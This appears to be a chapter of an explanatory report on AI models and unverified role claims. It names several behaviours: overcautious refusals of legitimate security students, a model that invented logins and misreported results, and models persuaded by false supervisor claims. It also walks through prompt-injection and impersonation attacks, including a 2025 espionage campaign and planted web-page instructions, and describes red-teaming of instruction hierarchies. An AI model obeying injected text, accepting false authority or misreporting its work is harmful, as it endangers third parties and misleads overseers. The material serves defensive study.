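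### Whether to believe an unverified claim

General-access models still have to respond to people they can't identify. The constitution suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message in a given setting and choose the response that works best across the whole group. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the result. Others are fine even if most senders mean harm, because those senders could do little harm with the answer or because the answer is very useful to the others.

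The reasoning can be written as a simple inequality. Let p be the share of requests that come from people who would misuse the answer, b the benefit of answering an honest request, and h the additional harm from answering a dishonest one, beyond what that person could do without the model. Answering is better than refusing when:

(1 − p) × b > p × h

If one request in a thousand is dishonest, answering is worthwhile unless the harm from a dishonest request is at least 999 times the benefit from an honest one. Giving a maximum dose that appears in any pharmacy reference book easily meets this test because the potential harm is small. Helping with a weapon that could kill thousands fails it at almost any rate of dishonesty.

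The main reason to believe people about their roles is that honest requests usually far outnumber dishonest ones, and each honest person is worse off when refused. A nurse may lose time during a shift, or a security engineer may leave a weakness unrepaired. Anthropic regards needless refusal as a real drawback rather than a safe default. The model is also only one of several safeguards. OpenAI, for instance, automatically monitors for violations of its usage policies, and after human review it may refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police.

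There is also a moral argument that a model has behaved well if it acts sensibly on what it has been told, even if the information later proves false. Similarly, someone who lies to a pharmacist to get a drug carries much of the blame for what happens next, and a pharmacist who made reasonable checks carries less.

The first argument against these rules is that anyone can easily claim a role. Suppose 1,000 people ask how to get into a particular kind of network, and ten of them intend to attack one. If 30% of the honest people and all ten attackers say they work in security, then 307 people make the claim. About 3.3% of those people are attackers, compared with 1% of everyone who asked, so in this example the claim ought to make the model slightly more suspicious.

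The result depends on how many attackers lie about their role. If only one of the ten does, attackers make up about 0.3% of those who claim the role, and the claim is mildly reassuring. But the claim becomes weaker evidence as more attackers learn that it works on a permissive model. A developer who measured p before releasing such a model could find p much higher a few months later.

Counting people can also mislead. One attacker with an automated system may send more requests than hundreds of honest engineers, so p can be large even when nearly all users are honest. And h may fall on someone who never used the model. Blaming the liar doesn't return a stolen file to its owner, and it deters very little if the liar is anonymous or in a country that won't prosecute.

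These arguments support different policies for different requests. For information that is easy to find and could do only limited harm, a model can reasonably take people at their word about their role. For an agent that acts on other people's computers, the potential harm is much larger, and the people who would suffer it have no say in whether the model believes the claim.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

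In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about an operation it had detected in mid-September. Anthropic attributed the operation, with high confidence, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations worldwide, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases.

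The attackers told Claude that they worked for a legitimate cybersecurity firm and were using it for defensive testing. They had no evidence for this, and the claim reached Claude as ordinary text. They also used other deceptions, so Anthropic's account doesn't establish how much of the work Claude would have refused without this claim.

Based on activity on its own service, Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80–90% of the campaign and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decisions in each intrusion effort. Claude sometimes invented login details or reported that it had obtained secret information that was in fact public.

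Over the following ten days, Anthropic investigated the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also expanded its detection systems and developed better classifiers, programs that flag activity likely to be malicious.

The argument that most people are honest is weak in this case. Most people who asked Claude for help with security testing may well have been honest, but one dishonest group was enough to put about 30 organisations at risk. Responsibility did shift to the liars, in the sense that few people would blame Claude more than the attackers, but that did not help the organisations they broke into. Banning the accounts stopped the group from using them again but could not undo the intrusions.

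Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse data from the campaign, and argued that defenders need the abilities attackers had misused. A model that refused all such work would have hindered the investigators as well as the spies.

A chain of command would not have exposed the lie, because the attackers didn't pretend to be Anthropic or to outrank anyone in the conversation. They gave instructions through the normal channel as users of the product, and lied about their employer and purpose. OpenAI's rule that hacking requires explicit authorisation has the same gap if the model accepts the user's word that they have it. The permission that makes a security test legitimate comes from the network's owner, who took no part in this conversation. Claude had no record of the owner's consent to check, and the software around it didn't require one.

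In the January 2026 constitution, written after these events, Anthropic still asks Claude to use judgement about unverified roles. One of the constitution's absolute prohibitions covers cyber operations that are clearly intended for a harmful offensive purpose and could do substantial damage, but these prohibitions apply only in flagrant cases, where Claude knows that it is doing the forbidden thing or thinks it quite likely. An attacker who convincingly claims to be a defender makes the case look less flagrant. Claude then uses its judgement instead of the fixed rule, and the same claim counts in the attacker's favour.

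Both companies now also run programmes that check people's identity before relaxing safeguards on cybersecurity work. A verified identity is much harder to fake than a job title in a chat message, but it does not show that a network's owner has agreed to a security test.

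## Experiments on whether models can tell who is speaking

OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules assume that a model can tell an operator's instruction from text that only resembles one. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) divides the model's task into three stages: finding the instructions in the input, working out from their sources which ones a higher-ranking instruction overrides, and writing a response that follows only the rest. If an assistant reveals a salary because of an instruction in an email, the response alone doesn't show which of the three stages failed.

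### How models represent the source of text

Ye and colleagues looked for the mistake inside the model. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which it updates as it processes the text. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that use these numbers to estimate which label a token carried. For training data, they took passages of web text and presented each one under five labels: system message, user message, the model's reasoning, its reply and a tool result. Because the words stayed the same, the probes could learn only the effect of the label. Ordinary conversations would have been less suitable, because user messages and tool results differ in wording as well as in label.

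They then ran the probes on a conversation about gardening. With the correct labels, the probes gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. This figure was 83% when the researchers removed every label and 85% when they labelled the whole conversation as user text. In the latter case, the probes gave only a 2% probability that the reasoning came from the user. Although the probes had learned from labels alone, they responded to how the text was written.

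The result was the same in four models and 200 real conversations. The researchers relabelled user messages as tool results, much as an agent might receive a request hidden in a web page. If labels had determined how the models represented the text, the probability of "user" should have fallen to about zero. It stayed between 76% and 88%, and the probability of "tool" never exceeded 20%. The models often treated text that resembled a trusted source as if it came from that source.

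To find out whether this affects behaviour, Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 trials in which an agent summarised a web page containing the same instruction to send a private file to an outside server. They sorted the trials by how strongly the probe associated the instruction with the user. The agent sent the file 2% of the time in the lowest group and 70% in the highest. The text around the instruction varied, so some other feature of it might have raised both the probe's score and the rate of sending, but the relationship held when the researchers controlled for the main difference between trials. They could also take the measurement before the agent wrote anything. They suggest that a mismatch between a label and a probe's estimate might serve as an early warning.

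The probe results may also explain why long system messages become somewhat less effective. The later a token appeared in the input, the less the probes associated it with the system, even when it had a system label. An important restriction at the end of a long set of instructions may therefore carry less weight than the operator intended.

Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist prompt injection mainly by recognising attacks they have seen in training, which would help little against new attacks. They cite earlier work in which human attackers succeeded almost 100% of the time against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. They tested four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, much smaller than the largest commercial systems. A simple probe can also miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form.

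### Message labels against rank, expertise and consensus

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how six models from 2024 responded to 1,200 prompts, each containing two harmless formatting rules that conflicted. For example, the system message might ask for at least ten sentences and the user message for fewer than five, so a program could check which rule the response had followed. When given only one rule, the models followed it 74.8–90.8% of the time. When the rules conflicted, they followed the system message in only 9.6–45.8% of responses, averaged across several versions of the test. GPT-4o did slightly worse than the smaller GPT-4o mini.

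The researchers then put both rules in one user message and attributed them to different sources. In some messages, a chief executive wanted one rule and an intern the other. In others, a paper in *Nature* recommended one and a personal blog the other, or 90% of experts favoured one and a minority the other. The table shows the share of responses that followed the rule from the higher-ranking source, leaving out responses that followed neither.

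| Model | System over user | Executive over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Geng and colleagues conclude that social standing influences models more than message labels do, probably because models learn about bosses and experts from large amounts of ordinary writing and about labels only in later training. Every row of the table fits that conclusion, but status did not always have much influence. The researchers swapped which rule came from which speaker, so a model that ignored status should score about 50%. The chief executive's status had almost no effect on Qwen, and Claude followed the intern more often than the executive. Only consensus influenced all three models. Scores for system messages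 were also below 50%, so the models followed the user's rule more often than the system's. The user's rule may have had an advantage because the user message also contained the task.

Results from other experiments differ on which kinds of status matter. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that telling a model about its partner's credentials, such as a doctorate and 18 years of experience, made a difference of only 6%, which could easily have been chance. Explicitly stating who had authority over whom had more effect. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), one agent asked another for something the other should refuse, and agents in the lower-status position complied more often. The requests came from a standard test set that includes some mild ones, such as asking for a dirty joke, so the result is weak evidence about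 dangerous requests.

Newer models follow system messages far more reliably. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini gave the system message priority in 84% of conflicts that people had written to defeat earlier OpenAI models, and scored 92% on a public test of system instructions. Geng used different tests, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

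### What happens when someone states a job or permission

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) found that models were less likely to help with security work when the user claimed to be authorised. This is the opposite of what we might expect from a model that defers to rank. The study covered 2,390 legitimate requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B) refused, deflected or gave only vague help in 12.2% of cases.

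When students mentioned their authorization, for instance by saying they were on the defending team, the refusal rate was 21.8%, compared with 11.6% when they didn't. Among requests that used attack vocabulary, the rate was 50.0% with a mention of authorization and 28.7% without one. Students may have mentioned authorization mostly when asking for something sensitive, so Campbell and colleagues reworded refused requests to remove the claim. The refusal rate for those tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Part of that fall could have come from trying again, because a model's answer varies between runs. The percentages imply that only about 6% of all requests mentioned authorization.

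Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate such claims with attackers, who often pose as security researchers. That suspicion is statistically reasonable under some assumptions about how many attackers lie. In this competition it led only to mistakes, and the students had no way to prove to the model that they were telling the truth.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models in *The Follow-Up Effect*. The models had to approve or deny requests such as refunds and insurance claims. Each model received written criteria, a verified fact sheet and a note from the customer that was labelled as unverified. The researchers wrote 130 requests that the criteria clearly ruled out because one piece of evidence was missing. They then added various messages, including a false statement that a supervisor had already approved the request.

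Seed-2.0-Mini approved 42.1% of the requests that included the false supervisor's statement with reasoning on, and 3.6% with it off. Reasoning made this model more likely to accept the false statement, although it helped some other models reject false facts. GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced model in the study, approved none of the requests in any condition. Its perfect score should be discounted slightly, because the researchers kept only test cases that it had already judged should be denied.

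The timing of a claim also mattered. Yao and colleagues compared a false claim inside the original request with the same claim in a separate message afterwards. The separate message led to more approvals in six of seven model settings, by as much as 43 percentage points, and a repeat of the experiment confirmed the difference in four. In one case, a customer told Claude Haiku 5.5 that a receipt was attached when it wasn't. The model approved the request when the customer said this after a denial, but rejected it when the same words came with a fresh request. Both times, the label identified the words as the customer's. Ordinary software could have checked for the attachment.

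A model can also create its own evidence of a role. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) told five models that the user was one of their developers, and all five rejected the claim. The researchers then asked each model to devise a test of the claim. Claude refused, and ChatGPT set questions but said the answers could show only knowledge. Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.2 set questions, marked the answers and accepted the user as a developer. The conversation contained no employee record or login, and the models had no answer key.

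Abbas and Xu found no change in what the user was allowed to do. Llama still refused to reveal passwords and network addresses. The evidence for Qwen and Mistral is weaker because it consists largely of the models' own answers when the researchers asked whether the new status changed anything. The danger lies in the software around the model. If an application saves "verified developer" in its memory, the model may treat the note as an established fact in a later session. Abbas and Xu recommend that only an external login system be allowed to create or change a record of who someone is.

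### Training models to rank instructions by source

Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024 training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, an early version of the ranking in OpenAI's chain of command. The effect of such training is visible in Geng's results. When GPT-4o pointed out a conflict in its response, it then followed the lower-ranking rule only 0.7% of the time, compared with 37.7% for Llama 70B. But GPT-4o pointed out the conflict in only 12% of responses.

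In 2026 Guo and colleagues at OpenAI published a stronger form of this training. Each exercise starts with a high-ranking instruction, such as never to reveal a particular PIN, and a short program that checks whether a response obeys it. A second model acts as the attacker. It writes a lower-ranking message designed to make the first model disobey, tests it, and revises it several times. The first model then responds to the final version and receives a reward if the program finds that it obeyed the high-ranking instruction. Because the attacker always tests its messages on the current version of the first model, the exercises get harder as training goes on.

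A model could score well on such exercises by refusing everything that mentions a PIN, so Guo and colleagues included harmless requests that look forbidden and counted refusing them as a failure. When they left out these harmless requests, the model resisted attacks slightly better, but its average helpfulness score on safety tests dropped from 0.773 to 0.613. The same trade-off affects Campbell's students, because a model that resists impostors by refusing everyone would not help them.

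The training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests of the hierarchy from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its score on an internal test of prompt injection against agents rose from 44% to 100%. It also improved against kinds of attack that were not in its training, including fake system messages. This is some evidence that models can do more than memorise known attacks, but it doesn't establish that the model now represents sources correctly. Results on science and mathematics tests hardly changed, but the model did worse in ordinary conversation. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of user preference also declined.

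Guo and colleagues hired 127 people to attack the model repeatedly and paid a bounty for success, because a fixed test can't show how a model fares against people who learn from their failures. Each person received ten assignments covering the original model, the trained model, and the trained model with a monitor that checked its responses for violations.

| Target | Assignments in which the attacker succeeded | Average attempts per assignment | Success per attempt |
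|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 36.2% | 33 | 1.5% |
| After training | 11.7% | 52 | 0.4% |
| After training, with monitor | 7.1% | 43 | 0.2% |

Attackers worked harder against the trained model and succeeded about a third as often. That is a large improvement for a company facing one casual attacker, but a public service faces many attackers, and only one needs to succeed. If 17 people each had an independent 11.7% chance, at least one would succeed about 88% of the time, though the figure would be lower if some tasks were much harder than others.

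The researchers also trained an attacking model against a frozen copy of the trained defending model. The attacker's success rate started low and climbed steadily, though the monitor slowed its progress considerably. In practice a developer could retrain the defending model too, but an attacker may find a weakness before the next update.

Following the hierarchy perfectly wouldn't help an assistant detect a false role claim. When the invented firm's temporary worker claims to be a payroll officer, the claim is consistent with the operator's rule that only payroll officers may change wage details, so the assistant has no conflicting instructions to rank.

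### Marking the source inside the model

A conventional label marks the source of a message at its start, and the model has to keep track of that source through the text that follows. Instructional segment embedding, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024, marks every token with its source. When the model converts a token into numbers, it adds another set of learned numbers that represents the source, such as system, user or data. An outsider who writes a message can't alter these numbers because the software assigns them. But the developer has to change the model's design and train it to use them, so an operator can't simply add the method to a finished model.

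Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, developed a method called V-Steer that needs no training. As a model prepares its response, many small components called attention heads combine information from earlier tokens. V-Steer calculates how much the higher-ranking and lower-ranking instructions each contribute to the first word of the response. Wherever the lower-ranking one contributes more, it rescales the information that the head has stored. The head's output becomes:

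o = Σₜ αₜ mₜ vₜ

Here vₜ is the stored information for token t and αₜ is the weight the head gives it. The multiplier mₜ is greater than 1 for the higher-ranking instruction, less than 1 for the conflicting one, and 1 for everything else.

On Geng's formatting conflicts, V-Steer raised the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B followed the system message from 6.8% to 83.5%. On one version of the test, it raised the rate for Llama 3.1 70B from 4.9% to 92.0%. V-Steer makes its changes once, before the response begins, and hardly affects generation speed, while methods that adjust the attention weights directly can make a model up to 2.4 times slower.

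These gains were measured on harmless, fixed conflicts, with nobody revising messages to get around the method. V-Steer also needs access to the model's internal workings, which customers of a commercial model rarely have, and something must first identify and rank the two conflicting passages. When Zeng and colleagues reversed the ranking, weakening the rule attributed to a chief executive and strengthening the intern's, Llama 3.1 8B's obedience to the executive fell from 42.1% to 14.9%. The method would therefore enforce a mistaken ranking as effectively as a correct one.

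In an earlier experiment, *Who is In Charge?* tried to strengthen system messages by shifting a model's internal numbers in a direction associated with obedience. The shift made the model follow instructions more often, whether they came from the system or the user. Even shifts in random directions increased compliance. V-Steer partly avoids this problem by changing only the stored information for particular passages.

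### Fences and signatures in the prompt

Operators who can't alter a model can still fence the text they send it, which means putting markers around a passage and stating how much authority it has. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) gives each passage a numbered privilege level and tells the model that lower numbers take precedence. This allows many more levels than the usual four or five labels, and different levels within one message. But models responded differently when the numbers changed and their order didn't, which shouldn't happen with a dependable access control.

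Markings improve obedience. The 2025 version of *Control Illusion* tested prompts that explained the priority of one rule and marked it explicitly. GPT-4o's obedience to that rule rose from 47.0% to 75.1%, and Qwen's from 10.1% to 53.7%. In these prompts, the explanation was in the user message, where it worked slightly better than in the system message for most models. This is a problem for security because users can write in the user message too. A marking made of ordinary text has authority only if the surrounding software prevents everyone else from producing one.

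A system instruction saying that everything the customer writes is unverified can also help. In tests by Yao and colleagues, it reduced approvals of false claims sent after a denial to 5.2% or less for three of the four model families. It worked less well in two settings after the reviewer had promised to consider more information. It also made Claude Haiku less likely to approve requests whose missing evidence was in the verified fact sheet. Guo and colleagues found that repeating the higher-ranking instruction after the user's message helped the original GPT-5-Mini. For the trained model, such additions gave little extra protection and caused a larger loss of ability, and some made it less robust.

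A digital signature would make a fence much harder to forge. The sender's software uses a secret key to compute a code from the text, and the receiving software checks the code before the text reaches the model. Any change to the text makes the check fail, and an attacker without the key can't produce a valid code. Ordinary software has to do the check, because a model can't be relied on to do the calculation. Even after the check, the model receives the approved text alongside everything else in its input and can give a stranger's words too much weight.

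A signature also covers any text the sender pastes into the message. If a payroll officer pastes a supplier's email into a request and the software signs the whole message, the supplier's words carry the officer's authority. To prevent this, the software would have to sign the officer's words separately and mark the email as someone else's. The model might still follow the email, so a limit on the payment tool, such as those in CaMeL and similar designs, would still matter.

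## Verified exemptions: OpenAI's Daybreak and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

OpenAI and Anthropic now run programmes in which the company, rather than the model, decides whether a user is a security researcher. Each company checks who an applicant is, records the result against an account, and relaxes the cybersecurity safeguards on requests from that account.

Anthropic had already done this on a smaller scale for a different danger. By May 2025 it was using classifiers to block answers that would help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it exempted some customers whose legitimate work would have been blocked. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says that staff vetted each customer by hand, checking whether the organisation was genuine, whether it complied with Anthropic's policies and how well it protected information.

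The same report describes how an attacker might abuse such an exemption, either by getting approved or by stealing an approved customer's API key, a secret code that lets software use the model without a person logging in. Anthropic thought this unlikely, partly because it monitored how exempt customers used the model. It also paid outside firms to look for leaked keys, especially for markets selling keys from exempt organisations. Such keys are worth more to a thief than ordinary ones, so a company that grants exemptions also has to protect its customers' accounts.

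### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026, alongside a programming model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains the reason for the programme with an example. A request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" may come from someone who wants to repair the code or from someone who wants to attack a system that runs it. Because the wording is the same in both cases, restrictions that stop attackers also obstruct honest work.

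In the pilot, individuals could verify their identity online, and a business could request access for its whole team. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, developers who had lost access to GPT-5.3-Codex after automated monitoring flagged them could regain it by joining the programme. OpenAI hoped that very few people would need to do this, and planned to replace most checks on whole accounts with checks on individual requests.

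In April OpenAI announced that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added higher tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves. The highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model OpenAI had trained to refuse security work less often. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that risk depends on the user as well as the model, and that the company should not decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI wanted objective criteria, such as identity checks, that it could increasingly automate.

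OpenAI launched Daybreak, a wider set of security products, in May. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* describes three levels of model, including the general-purpose GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access. On 10 August OpenAI split the access programme into the two tiers it still uses, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malicious software, responding to break-ins and checking that fixes work. Red is for what OpenAI calls advanced, authorized work, including penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Everyone else has the Standard level, with the normal safeguards.

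OpenAI published a test that shows how differently the tiers work. It gave its models requests for advanced attack techniques and counted how often they complied:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, normal safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference to these requests because it removed only OpenAI's filters around the model, and GPT-5.6 Sol still refused because of its training. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that the company trained a separate model to get past these refusals and limited who could use it. The test covers only the most sensitive kinds of work, so the 2.0% doesn't mean that Blue is useless to someone investigating a break-in. The 95.0% doesn't measure judgement either,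 since a model that helped everyone who asked, including criminals, would score even higher.

### Turning the exemption on

An individual who applies for Blue must show a government identity document and pass further checks, including on the condition of their device. OpenAI uses a company called Persona for this. The applicant also needs a hardware security key, a small physical device that must be present at each login. The key holds a secret that nobody can copy off it, so a criminal who tricks the owner into revealing a password still can't log in. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that the identity check connects a real person to the account and the key protects it afterwards.

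OpenAI first gave existing individual members until 1 September 2026 to start using hardware keys, but the deadline in its current guidance is 1 October. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't qualify. Members who later turn off the required account security can lose their approval and must repeat the identity check to get it back.

For businesses, Persona verifies the company and OpenAI then decides which tier suits it. Red is open only to organisations, apart from a few individual exceptions, and the organisations must make staff log in through a single company-controlled system. Access to GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on 5 November, requires further approval. By default, the model accepts requests from software only if they come from network addresses the customer has registered.

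OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes two more steps that are required after approval before Daybreak takes effect. First, an administrator at the customer enables Daybreak for particular staff roles, or for a particular project if the customer's software calls the model directly. The user then has to turn it on for the request, using a switch in OpenAI's Codex app that is off by default or, in software, a field sent with the prompt. If the user doesn't turn it on, OpenAI applies the normal safeguards.

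The field is an out-of-band role signal, so text in an email, on a web page or in the chat can't set it, even if a user types "I am approved for Daybreak Red". OpenAI also checks the field against its record of what the customer may use, so a customer without approval can't get Red by asking for it. Ferraiolo and Kuhn's rules for roles require the same check.

Leaving the exemption off by default also follows the principle of least privilege. A security analyst who uses the same account to write a holiday rota does not need a more permissive model for that task, and the normal safeguards still apply to any hostile text that reaches the model during it.

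OpenAI forbids customers to give outsiders access to Daybreak, whether by connecting it to a public chatbot, reselling it or passing other people's requests through it. Otherwise an anonymous visitor to a company's website could use an exemption that OpenAI had granted to the company's security staff, which would make the website a confused deputy. Firms that want to serve clients have to join a separate partner programme, which OpenAI expanded in August (OpenAI, *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026). For managed services, OpenAI requires the partner's own trained staff to operate the model, while the client receives the outcome.

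### Anthropic's three tiers

On 6 October 2026, Anthropic replaced the single level of access in its programme with three, which are described in *Cyber Verification Program*. Defense Access covers much the same work as Daybreak Blue. Red Team Access is for penetration testers and others whose main work is attacking systems with permission, and an organisation may give it to at most 75 people. Specialized Access has a limit of 25 people and is for testing systems such as power grids, flight software and the networks that carry payments between banks. Running a power grid doesn't qualify a company for this level, because most of its security staff defend the grid and can do so with Defense Access.

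| | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's programme |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive work | Blue | Defense Access |
| Authorised attacks | Red | Red Team Access, up to 75 people |
| Work needing further approval | GPT-6 Cyber, within Red | Specialized Access, up to 25 people |
| Open to individuals | Blue | Defense Access |
| Who chooses the staff | Customer's administrator | Customer's administrator, except on smaller plans |
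| Turned on for each request | Yes, on most current models | No |
| Work for clients | Partner programme | Separate approval for each service |

Anthropic's evidence requirements get stricter with each tier. For Defense Access, an individual needs a government photo identity document and may have to take a live selfie, while an organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, Anthropic also wants evidence that the applicant does red-team work. A testing firm can cite a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a vulnerability. An in-house team has to prove that its employer runs a real security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check with a third party, such as a public register, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't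 enough. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

Anthropic also sets conditions on how customers log in. Organisations in the Defense tier must replace API keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working. From 15 December 2026, they must use short-lived credentials instead of these keys. Customers in the two higher tiers must already turn API keys off in Anthropic's own developer console. Applicants for those tiers must also confirm that they run background checks on staff and control the devices staff use for work.

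All of an organisation's administrators count towards the limit on the number of people, and if the total exceeds it, the whole organisation loses access until somebody removes the extra people. On Anthropic's Team plan, which is restricted to Defense Access, the exemption applies to everyone in the organisation and nobody can narrow it.

Some uses remain off limits in every tier, including mass destruction of data or devices, attacks that knock a service offline, physical damage, extortion and election interference. Anthropic also prohibits any request with a stated malicious purpose. Its safeguards against biological weapons and other dangers do not change.

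Both companies want to be able to see what exempt customers do. Anthropic requires these customers to let it retain their data, unless they already have an exemption from retention for certain models. This is a problem for security teams, whose prompts may describe unpatched vulnerabilities in their employer's network. Anthropic plans to address it with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes as combining zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. Eligible customers will be able to keep the records in cloud storage they control. OpenAI handles retention separately from Daybreak approval, but customers with zero retention generally need an additional arrangement, called Private Safety Processing, before they can use GPT-6 Cyber from their own software.

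### A testing firm applies

Suppose Fernside, an invented firm with nine penetration testers, wants to use Claude in its work. It is three years old and has no industry accreditation. Anthropic lets small firms like this apply but asks them for more documents. Fernside submits its business registration, a link to the page advertising its services, certificates for two of its testers and a contract from the past year with the client's name blacked out. One of its two administrators verifies their own identity and applies for Red Team Access.

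Anthropic aims to answer such applications in two weeks, though demand has slowed reviews. Fernside qualifies for Defense Access in the meantime. Even with the higher tier, it can't use Claude for clients, because approval covers only work on its own systems. It applies again to register its testing as a managed service, naming a company officer who takes responsibility, and waits about another week.

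An administrator then creates a separate workspace, a division of the firm's account, and adds the nine testers. The testers and the two administrators take up 11 of Fernside's 75 places. The bookkeeper isn't on the list, so requests from the bookkeeper's login get the normal safeguards.

An online shop hires Fernside and signs an agreement that names the servers it may test. A Fernside tester asks Claude to help determine whether a known flaw in one of those servers is a real danger or only theoretical. The request comes from the approved workspace, Anthropic's systems apply the Red Team safeguards, and Claude helps. The tester checks the result and writes it up for the shop, which reads the finished report but never prompts Claude itself.

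The tester doesn't need to mention being authorised. The students whom Campbell and colleagues studied had no verified account to rely on.

The shop then asks whether its website would survive a flood of traffic intended to knock it offline. The tester passes the question to Claude, and the safeguards block it. The shop has agreed to the test, and Fernside is the kind of firm the tier is for, but Anthropic prohibits such attacks in every tier, so Fernside will have to run the test without Claude.

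Fernside would follow a similar process for Daybreak. Persona would verify the business, an administrator would enable Red for the testers, and each tester would switch it on before making a request. OpenAI doesn't count security services sold to outsiders as internal work, so Fernside would also need to join the partner programme.

### What a verified account does not show

Verification establishes who holds an account. Hardware keys and short-lived credentials add good evidence that the person logging in is the holder or someone the holder chose. When something goes wrong, the company knows whom to contact and whose access to withdraw. Saltzer and Schroeder's requirement that records lead back to a principal is much easier to meet with a verified user than with an anonymous chat user.

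The effect on the odds is large. The earlier inequality for when a model should answer can be rearranged to compare the odds that a request is dishonest with the ratio of benefit b to harm h:

p / (1 − p) < b / h

A more permissive model raises h, because a dishonest user gets more from it. If h grows tenfold and b stays the same, the odds of dishonesty must fall to a tenth of what they were for the decision to stay the same. Checking passports and business records probably reduces the odds by more than that, and b rises too, since an honest tester gets more help. But those odds are an average over everyone with approval. On a stolen account, p is close to 1, and every request still gets the relaxed safeguards.

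The programmes have much less information about the target. An identity check would have made the 2025 espionage group's cover story harder to sustain, but a real security firm can still go beyond what its client agreed to. Suppose Fernside's tester notices that the shop's payments run through another company's server and asks Claude to test that server too. Both programmes forbid this, but neither requires the customer to upload the agreement for each job, so the account record won't show that the server is out of bounds. Anthropic relies on the firm's promise and on monitoring what the firm does.

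Verifying an account also doesn't establish who wrote each instruction that the account's agent reads. Fernside's tester might have Claude work through the shop's website as an agent. If a criminal has already broken into the site and left text on one page telling AI agents to attack a different address, Claude would read that text under Fernside's login with the exemption on, even though the tester never asked for such an attack.

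The exemption makes this case worse. On an ordinary account, safeguards might have blocked the attack even if the model had mistaken the criminal's text for the tester's, but Fernside's account has fewer safeguards. Its agents also encounter hostile material all the time, because security staff examine malicious software and systems that criminals have already entered. So the people with the strongest case for an exemption are also unusually exposed to prompt injection.

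OpenAI acknowledges the gap but leaves customers to fill much of it. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* tells developers that Trusted Access governs which models they may use and doesn't configure their "tools, environment, or engagement scope". If an agent can take sensitive actions, the developer should compare each proposed action with the approved scope before it runs, refuse anything outside it and ask a person about unclear cases. If the checking system breaks down, the agent should stop. Separate limits on files and network connections should apply regardless of what the model decides.

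This is complete mediation, and it would protect the payment company in the example. Fernside's software would store the list of servers from the agreement and block connections to any others, whether the attempt originated with the tester, the model or a criminal's web page. Hostile text could still redirect the agent to do something harmful on a listed server.

OpenAI has also tried to build restraint into the model. *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. In August the company had named both deliberate misuse and misalignment, in which a model pursues something its users didn't intend, as risks of reduced safeguards. It encouraged Daybreak customers to use a Codex mode that reviews risky actions before they run. Training for restraint is welcome, but it relies on the model correctly identifying the scope and who set it. The probe experiments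 by Ye and colleagues suggest that models often infer the source of text from its style.

OpenAI's penalties for suspicious activity also depend on records that the customer keeps. If a customer whose software serves many people attaches a different identifier to each person's requests, OpenAI can suspend one person, after warnings and a human review. Without the identifiers, it may suspend the whole organisation, and customers who want access back within seven days have to appeal. Even with a perfect identifier, though, OpenAI would identify the tester, not the criminal who wrote the web page.

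### Emergency access in hospitals

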